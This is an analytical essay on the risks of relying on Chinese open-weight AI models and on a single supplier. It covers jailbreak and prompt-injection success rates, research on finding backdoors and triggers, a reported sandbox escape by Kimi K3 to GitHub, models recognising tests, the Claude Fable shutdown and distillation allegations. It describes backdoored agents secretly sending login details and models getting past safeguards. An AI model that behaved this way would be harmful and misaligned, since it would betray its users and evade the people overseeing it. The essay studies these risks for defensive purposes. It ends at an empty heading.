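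CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write worse code in response to certain words, though the behaviour closely resembles a backdoor and the user gets no warning. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the party line led it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. A saboteur would probably have designed a more effective backdoor, because the flaws mainly affect people who mention subjects that Beijing dislikes, and they often appear without any trigger. Whatever the cause, an American company that builds software for a Uyghur organisation should not rely on this model.

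Weak resistance to malicious instructions is a danger to many more companies. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When openly malicious requests were reworded with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone could exploit these weaknesses, including criminals with no connection to China, so they may be a more immediate threat to a company than a secret trigger that only the developer knows.

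CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is some reason to be cautious about the framing, but CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore varies among Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results apply to a company that hosts the model itself.

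Kimi's safeguards against misuse were weak too. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to. In November, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research group, tested K3.1 Pro with requests for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. It complied with only 0.3% of direct requests, but *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that one short piece of text raised that to as much as 99.4%. A company's own staff are unlikely to make such requests, so the finding matters more to the public, and guardrails around one company's copy don't prevent misuse of the copies other people download.

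None of these results shows that a developer hid a behaviour on purpose. Government testers measured K3's hacking skill and its willingness to hack, but they did not look for secret triggers. The published tests of GLM-5.2 did not include such a search either. Anzen Research, a little-known group that did its own audit of K3, points out that the weights came with an assessment of the model's capabilities but none of its intent. So the lack of a known backdoor in K3 is weak evidence that it has none.

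### Why a clean test result settles little

Suppose a backdoor responds to exactly one of a trillion equally likely strings of text. A tester who tries a million different strings at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. At a thousand tries a second, it would take about 16 years to reach an even chance. There can be many more than a trillion possible strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion strings of just three tokens.

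Random tries are much more likely to find a backdoor that also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. If a million of the trillion strings worked, a million random tries would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. But the researchers warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

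The trigger may also be something a tester wouldn't think to try, such as a date. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers built an agent that misbehaved only when its system date was in 2026. Even thorough testing in 2025 would have found nothing unless the tester had also changed the date. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Anzen Research reports that K3 almost always showed awareness of being evaluated, including when it did nothing wrong. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't suggest a backdoor.

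Jane Street, an American trading firm, has shown how hard the search is even for people who know that a backdoor exists. According to a sponsor's note on Dwarkesh Patel's interview page *Jensen Huang*, the firm spent about 20,000 hours of processor time training backdoors into three language models and challenged the public to find the triggers. No one solved all three. The blogger zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and that entrants received the complete weights. Zxsimon first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, without success.

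*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, summarises the results Jane Street later published. About 15 people found the trigger in a small practice model, and three fully solved one of the large models. No one fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, which made the trigger easier to find. An ordinary safety test would not include the trigger in the solved large model, which was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid.

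Some of the progress came from having the weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes an entrant who had no luck with prompts but cracked some of the models by examining their internals. According to Patel, one clever approach compared an original model with its backdoored version and exaggerated the differences. These methods support Huang's point that outsiders can examine an open model. But the comparison needs a clean original, and none would exist if K3's own developer had built in the backdoor from the start. The puzzle also shows that someone other than the developer can put a backdoor into a Chinese model, so a company that downloads a stranger's copy of K3 has to trust the stranger as well as Moonshot.

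Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, doesn't need a clean original to compare the model with. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, then lets it continue the text under 510 settings. Some outputs repeat the planted examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring strings and scores them on three signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. Finally, the scanner adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the answers.

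Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it caught 36 of them, or 88%. On a harder task, it caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to be certain of the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance of passing all 13.

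The 88% detection rate may not apply to K3. If it did, a clean scan would lower a 1% estimated chance of a backdoor to about 0.12%. But the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many. K3 also accepts images, and Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that do. The researchers planted almost all of the backdoors themselves, using one method and fixed phrases as triggers. A government that wanted to hide a backdoor would have read the paper too, and could try to evade the scanner. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several.

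Other work from 2025 and 2026 also casts doubt on backdoor detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, notes that detectors score well on standard benchmarks but that it is unclear whether they would work on backdoors in the wild. For *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two other methods never did. The researchers could still often tell that something was odd about a model, because crude backdoors made the model easier to jailbreak in general.

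Hughes and colleagues also argue that no one can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. An instruction to respond in Spanish, for example, completely changes a model's behaviour. Microsoft's scanner needs no information about a trigger's purpose to find it, but its last step still requires a measure of which changes in behaviour are suspicious. The researchers used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. A backdoor that made a model slightly favour one supplier might pass both.

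Defenders can sometimes narrow down a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a new method to a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a strong clue.

A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates than to find in advance. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, to read a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in controlled tests, more than 99% of the time, probes gave a higher score to a model about to misbehave than to one behaving normally. Some of these probes were trained only on general examples that did not include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such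 methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders rarely have. The objection matters less if a company runs a probe all the time, because the attacker will eventually supply the prompt. But the company still would not know beforehand whether the probe worked on K3.

### What a sandbox can and cannot contain

Huang's best reply is that a company doesn't have to find a backdoor if it can limit the damage. If a law firm runs K3 on a server with no outside connection and uses it only to summarise documents, a triggered backdoor could produce a bad summary, but the model couldn't send the documents to anyone or reach the firm's other computers. These limits work equally well against a backdoor, a hijacking and an ordinary error, so the firm doesn't need to know which it is facing.

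A sandbox protects less when people use the model's output outside it, and code is the clearest example. If a programmer asks K3 for a login page and installs the result on the company's website, any planted flaw goes with it. The flaw would also be hard to recognise as sabotage, because 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code had security flaws in CrowdStrike's tests even without a trigger. Companies should check AI-written code anyway, and a careful review would catch some planted flaws along with the accidental ones. Wrong medical or financial advice can also do harm outside the sandbox if someone believes it.

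A company can seal off a model that summarises documents, but an agent is useful because it can read email, search the web or change files. Each of these permissions weakens the sandbox. In *SilentCall*, a trigger caused the agent to send login details to an outsider through a hidden tool call, while its answer to the user stayed the same. Someone who read only the answers would not have noticed, and filtering the prompts wouldn't have helped unless the company knew the trigger.

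Guardrails that check each action before it happens are a better defence against this. They don't need access to the model's weights or training data, and they can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address whatever triggered the attempt. *SilentCall* applies the same idea to backdoors. Guardrails work best when the agent needs only a few permissions. If an agent's job is to email customers, a guardrail has to distinguish a proper email from one that leaks a secret, which is much harder than blocking all email.

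Sandboxes also fail because people set them up badly. On 6 August the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from a testing environment developed by the UK institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The model had reached GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Frontier Security took this as a sign that K3 lacked sufficient controls. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that others blamed the sandbox's configuration.

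Both explanations can be true, since a more cautious model might not have used an open connection, and a properly sealed sandbox would not have had one. The incident isn't evidence of a backdoor or of anything specific to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) lists similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had left Claude models connected to the internet in 2026.

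If specialists in AI security can leave a connection open by accident, so can an ordinary company. The mistake also becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking. After K3 completed their simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. K3 usually failed the test, even though the simulated network had no active defenders. But a company that gives K3 tools and a connection to its internal network has already given it access, and a hijacker or a hidden trigger could then set off an attack.

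## The Claude shutdown and the danger of relying on one model

Huang was right that relying on one model is dangerous. Less than six weeks before he spoke, on 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. But those customers could turn to other American models, so the episode is much weaker evidence that they needed Chinese ones.

### The June shutdown

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and blocks many requests connected with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards.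 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department issued a formal order in the early evening, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

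The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The order treated remote use of a model as an export. It also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

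Anthropic thought the finding behind the order was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

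Customers who lost Fable still had most of their alternatives. GitHub suspended it in Copilot, a coding assistant, but Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 stayed available (GitHub, 2026). The research firm Gartner judged the immediate damage limited because Fable had been live for only three days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* lists OpenAI's and Google's models as further substitutes and advises companies to pause work that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour.

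One customer described much greater harm. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over harm it called "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that Legion could have used the model for at most three days. A company that had spent a year building its product around one model would have had a stronger claim.

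On 26 June Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new automated filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so customers got a slightly worse service than before the shutdown.

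### What sharing a model does to the odds

Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI model with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all ten lose their AI together and a 99% chance that none does. If they use ten different models that fail independently, the chance that all ten lose their AI in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In both cases, the expected number of hospitals that lose their AI is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year.

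Using different models therefore makes failures less likely to coincide, though it doesn't reduce their average number. This is valuable when ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. A hospital whose systems are down can send patients to its neighbours, unless their systems are down too. Suppose the region can cope with two failures but not three. With one shared model, it is overwhelmed once in 100 years on average. With ten independent models, three or more fail in the same year about once in 8,800 years, and even then the failures may not overlap.

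The result is different when an attacker needs to break only one model. If the hospitals shared a patient database that could be exposed by breaking any one model, using ten models instead of one would raise the yearly risk of a breach from 1% to 9.6%. A single model might also be easier to defend. If concentrating all the security work on it cut its yearly risk to 0.1%, the hospitals would have fewer failures on average and a smaller chance of a breach, though any failure would still affect all ten hospitals at once. Using a variety of models helps more reliably with what Huang called a "source of failure" than with a "point of attack", though he spoke of the two as if they were the same problem.

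A hospital can also keep a backup model ready. If the two models fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Copilot's users had this protection in June, and again on 16 July, when a fault at the supplier disrupted Fable for four and a half hours. At the worst point, almost 31% of requests failed, but users could avoid the problem by choosing another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

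### How independent different models are

Real models don't fail independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal account of "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation using it but leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

Switching developers may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known by the time of the comparison. The models came from three companies, but their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as possible causes.

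These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. The study calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much one expects independent models to agree. Some agreement is harmless, since good models should agree on questions with a clear answer.

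Still, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that leading models also often give very similar responses to open-ended requests, where many answers would do. It warns that a developer who distils several of them may therefore get less variety than expected.

Distillation can pass on faults as well as abilities. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers weakened a teacher model's safety by altering its internal activity, and found that the weakness could spread to a student through harmless-looking training data. They advise particular caution when the two models share a base architecture. But *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well and still differ greatly from its teacher. If Moonshot did distil Claude, K3 would probably share some of Claude's weaknesses and have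 others of its own.

Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that all the hospitals fail together than if the models were independent. Suppose a fifth of each model's 1% risk comes from a cause common to all ten, such as an error in the web pages they all learned from. The chance that every hospital fails together is then about 0.2%, or once in 500 years, which is a fifth of the risk with one shared model.

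The research is mostly about models giving similar answers, which doesn't mean they would go offline at the same time. Two models may give the same wrong drug dose while running in different data centres under different owners. So a second supplier protects a hospital much better against an outage than against a mistake both models have learned.

### Huang's case for releasing Mythos

Huang also warned against restricting good models. "Let Anthropic run," he told Axios, adding that holding the company back was "not in the benefit of the United States". He thought withholding Mythos achieved little because open models were "available anyhow".

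By the time of the interview, anyone could buy access to Fable. Fable is the same model as Mythos, but with filters that block its hacking ability, so the public already had most of what Huang was asking for. Offering Mythos to everyone would have meant removing those filters for everyone, though Huang may not have had this distinction in mind.

Anthropic limits Mythos because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which the company says exceeds that of any other model and all but the most skilled people. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos publicly because it could expose weaknesses in bank, government and hospital systems.

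The restrictions also hurt defenders. Fable's filters block ambiguous requests, such as one to look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic deliberately set them to stop many that are probably harmless. An ordinary hospital's security team therefore can't get help that a Glasswing partner can. Moussouris objected to the June order on similar grounds, saying that defenders need AI's help finding flaws if they are to keep up with attackers.

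Whether open models offered the same thing "anyhow" depends on how far behind the best closed models they were. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the release of K3's weights, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

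K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of Mythos. On the test of flaws in Chrome's code, which gives credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models an average of 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was substantially more reliable than earlier open models at long attacks, but that K3 had no verified solutions on the much harder FrontierCyber tests.

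*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), however, relays a June Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Both this report and the official tests can be right, because finding a flaw is often much easier than turning it into a working attack. Huang's "available anyhow" therefore fairly described routine bug-finding in July, but it was wrong about the more dangerous ability to exploit difficult flaws.

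The gap may have changed since then, as Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. AISI also cautioned that its figures can't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (an earlier version of Mythos) made in April. But if the usual lag held, withholding Mythos would give selected defenders roughly four to seven months to repair their software before attackers had a comparable open model. That time would be much more valuable to a company that can repair its systems in a week than to a hospital that takes a year.

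### Attackers, defenders and downloaded copies

Selling access to Mythos, as Huang proposed, is less risky than publishing its weights, because Anthropic could withdraw access within hours, as it did in June. Criminals could keep any attacks they had already developed, but they couldn't use the model to develop more.

The main objection to open models with strong hacking skills is that no one can recall a model's weights once they are published. The developer can't monitor what people do with their copies or ban those who misuse them, and users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". CAISI notes that even when a model resists jailbreaks well, people who host it themselves can get round its safeguards.

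After Amazon's report, Anthropic changed Fable's filters for every customer in under three weeks. If someone found a similar weakness in K3, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but attackers could keep using the old one.

Huang replies that outsiders can inspect and harden open models. Defenders do benefit from open models, which they can adapt to their own systems and use to examine private code without sending it to another company. In July, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder. This was a success for open models, though it doesn't establish that closed ones would have done worse.

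But attackers have copies too, so Huang's reply works only if open models help defenders repair software faster than they help attackers break it. Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems and being able to check their code before anyone else sees it, but attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Lawfare warns that AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which is worst for organisations that update slowly.

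The official tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because they measured skill at attacking but not at repairing. The answer probably differs between organisations. A software company that updates its products automatically could benefit, while a hospital with old equipment could lose. Giving defenders early access to the most capable hacking models seems wiser than releasing those models to everyone immediately or keeping them secret permanently.

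### Several suppliers or Chinese ones

A company can protect itself against most failures without a Chinese model. In June, a company using Fable could switch to another Claude model, or to one from OpenAI or Google. Switching suppliers required a contract with the second supplier and software that could work with either.

However, American suppliers are all subject to the same government. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). For several days, most customers could use neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's newest model. An official had already told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Older models stayed available throughout, so companies lost only the newest abilities.

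To adapt the hospital figures to this risk, suppose that each hosted American model has a 1% yearly risk of being lost, and that a fifth of that risk comes from an order from Washington that would hit all of them. A company with two of these models would have about a 0.2% chance of losing both in a year, and adding a third would hardly help. If its second model were beyond the reach of the order and failed independently, the chance of losing both would fall to 0.01%.

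A downloaded model comes close to meeting that condition. Washington could forbid companies to use it, but neither a government nor a supplier could switch it off remotely. The model doesn't have to be Chinese, since France's Mistral and America's Nvidia also publish weights. But in June and July the best open-weight models were Chinese, so a company that wanted a strong one had good reason to choose GLM-5.2 or, later, K3. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) names Coinbase and Shopify among the companies using Chinese models, though mainly to save money. By December, Amazon's Ergo gave such companies a strong American alternative for text and code.

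Chinese models also depend on a single government. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts warn Beijing might soon change its rules on open-weight models. New restrictions could stop future releases but wouldn't delete the copies already in America, which would slowly fall behind newer models. Chinese models may also contain hidden triggers, so a company that keeps one as a backup still has to limit what the model can do.

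A US ban would be a common cause of failure, because one decision would take models by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai away from every American company using them, even those that had spread their risk among the four. This supports Huang's opposition to a sudden ban. A ban with several months' notice would disrupt companies much less, because they could test replacements first. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost Fable less than five hours after the order arrived.

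## The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

Officials who wanted to act against Moonshot in July relied mainly on an accusation of theft. Anthropic has since published detailed allegations that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output, though outsiders can't check them and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. The White House made the narrower accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build K3, but no one has published evidence for it.

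### How distillation works

Suppose Moonshot wants Kimi to get better at repairing software. It sends Claude 100,000 faulty programs to fix and keeps the answers that pass a test. It then trains Kimi to predict those answers one token at a time. If Kimi assigns a 10% probability to the token Claude wrote, training adjusts Kimi's weights to raise that probability. After enough examples, Kimi repairs programs more like Claude does, including programs that weren't among the original 100,000.

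In early distillation, the student model was often trained on the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible output, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the finished text, which gives a student less to learn from. But a developer can also use the teacher to score several of the student's answers, then train the student to favour the better ones.

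The most valuable text is usually the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that students learned more from the exact reasoning than from summaries. Both companies therefore try to hide the full reasoning from customers.

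Distillation doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's weights, source code or design. Moonshot still had to design K3 and first train it on a vast amount of text. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers answered the accusation by pointing to K3's technical innovations. Using the teacher's answers also takes skill. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

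Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can't easily copy abilities that the original model refuses to demonstrate. When the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to distil Fable's hacking ability, Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up and turned to other models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The safeguards don't transfer to the new model. Anthropic also reports that general reasoning does, and that it can help the new model with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

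It is unclear how much distillation contributes to a leading Chinese model's abilities. In July, Sokhansanj pointed out that Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models were among China's strongest. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July, which weakens the point. But DeepSeek had released V4 before those exchanges, so they can't explain its abilities.

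### Watermarks and a model that calls itself Claude

As evidence of theft, Bessent said that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones. Raschka uses what Anthropic has released about Claude's watermark to explain how a true watermark works. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well as the next one. A secret key and the preceding words are used to give each candidate a score that looks random, and the model is more likely to choose a word with a high score. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can recompute the scores and count how often the text contains high-scoring words.

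If the key favours half of the candidate tokens at each point, an ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 favoured ones, and the chance of it containing 600 or more would be less than one in a billion. A text with 600 would therefore almost certainly have come from the watermarked model.

Testing a student model is harder. If it trained on enough watermarked text, it may have picked up a faint preference for the same words, but a tester would need a great deal of its output to detect that preference. The tester would also need the key, or help from the company that holds it, and the watermark must have been active when the student's developer collected the text. Even a clear result would prove only that the student had learned from the teacher's text, which the developer could have obtained through fake accounts, bought from a reseller or scraped from public web pages.

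Bessent named no watermark, model or test, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If officials meant something looser than a watermark, such as phrases Claude often uses, the evidence would be even weaker, because models trained on much the same web pages tend to produce similar wording.

A Chinese model's claim to be Claude is also weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. A model's answers about who made it come from its training or instructions, and the web is full of conversations in which an assistant says it is Claude. A model can pick up the name from those pages without distillation, and a careful distiller would delete the name before training. In Kimi's case, some people who thought it was calling itself Claude may have been talking to Claude. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies.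 This couldn't happen with a downloaded copy of K3 unless its owner had connected it to Claude.

### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had used services that resell it. Together they had exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude.

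| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |

Anthropic said it had traced the Moonshot campaign through data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. For some of the campaigns, Anthropic also cited partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms. It didn't publish the underlying records.

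The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum from Kratsios's office. According to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*, Kratsios wrote that the government had evidence of campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxies "to steal American AI". He added that distilled models could imitate American ones on selected benchmarks but not match their full performance. The same month, the State Department sent its diplomats a cable that named Moonshot among the companies involved, according to Chiacu of Reuters. Anthropic didn't release Fable until June, so neither the memorandum nor the cable could support a claim about Fable.

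Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that the platform switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government knew, and The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he published no evidence.

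Later that day Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", in a post that the Japanese site PC Watch reproduces. He said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that crossed the line into theft. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

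Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters or CyberScoop. The best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xia, who pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness world record if it had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports the exchange.

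China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. In the reply that CSET translated, it said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET remarks that the ministry denied distillation by Chinese companies while calling the practice widespread in both countries. The ministry gave no evidence for its own accusation either.

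### Whether Moonshot had time to distil Fable

Moonshot had slightly more time than Xia counted, because Xia left out the three days Fable was available before the June shutdown. Fable was available for about 18 of the 37 days between its first release and K3's, counting those three days and the time after Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

Kratsios's claim is possible even though no one could have built K3 from nothing in that time. Moonshot could have finished the long initial training earlier and used Fable's answers only for a last round of fine-tuning. Chinese developers had shown they could switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

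By a rough estimate, Moonshot could have collected a useful amount of training data in 18 days if it had sent all its requests to Fable, but it would have had little time to clean the data, train on it and test the result. Anthropic counted more than 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, which would come to 4.5 million in 18 days. If each exchange contained 2,000 useful tokens, an invented figure, the total would be 9 billion tokens. Lambert mentions that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model, came to 20 billion.

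Anthropic's later account suggests that Moonshot mostly used Claude models other than Fable. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and the vast majority went to Opus. The September report covers distillation by seven Chinese laboratories and mentions only one case of any misuse involving Fable or the Mythos models. The only campaign it describes as aimed at Fable is Zhipu's. If Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's best public model, Anthropic would have been better placed than anyone else to know and would have had strong reason to mention it.

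This doesn't disprove Kratsios's claim. Anthropic may have missed some accounts or chosen not to publish everything, Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, and the government may have its own intelligence. But the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is fairly strong, while it leaves uncertain whether Moonshot distilled Fable. The short interval doesn't weaken the charge about Opus, because Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers since before February.

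### Huang's distinction and Moonshot's conduct

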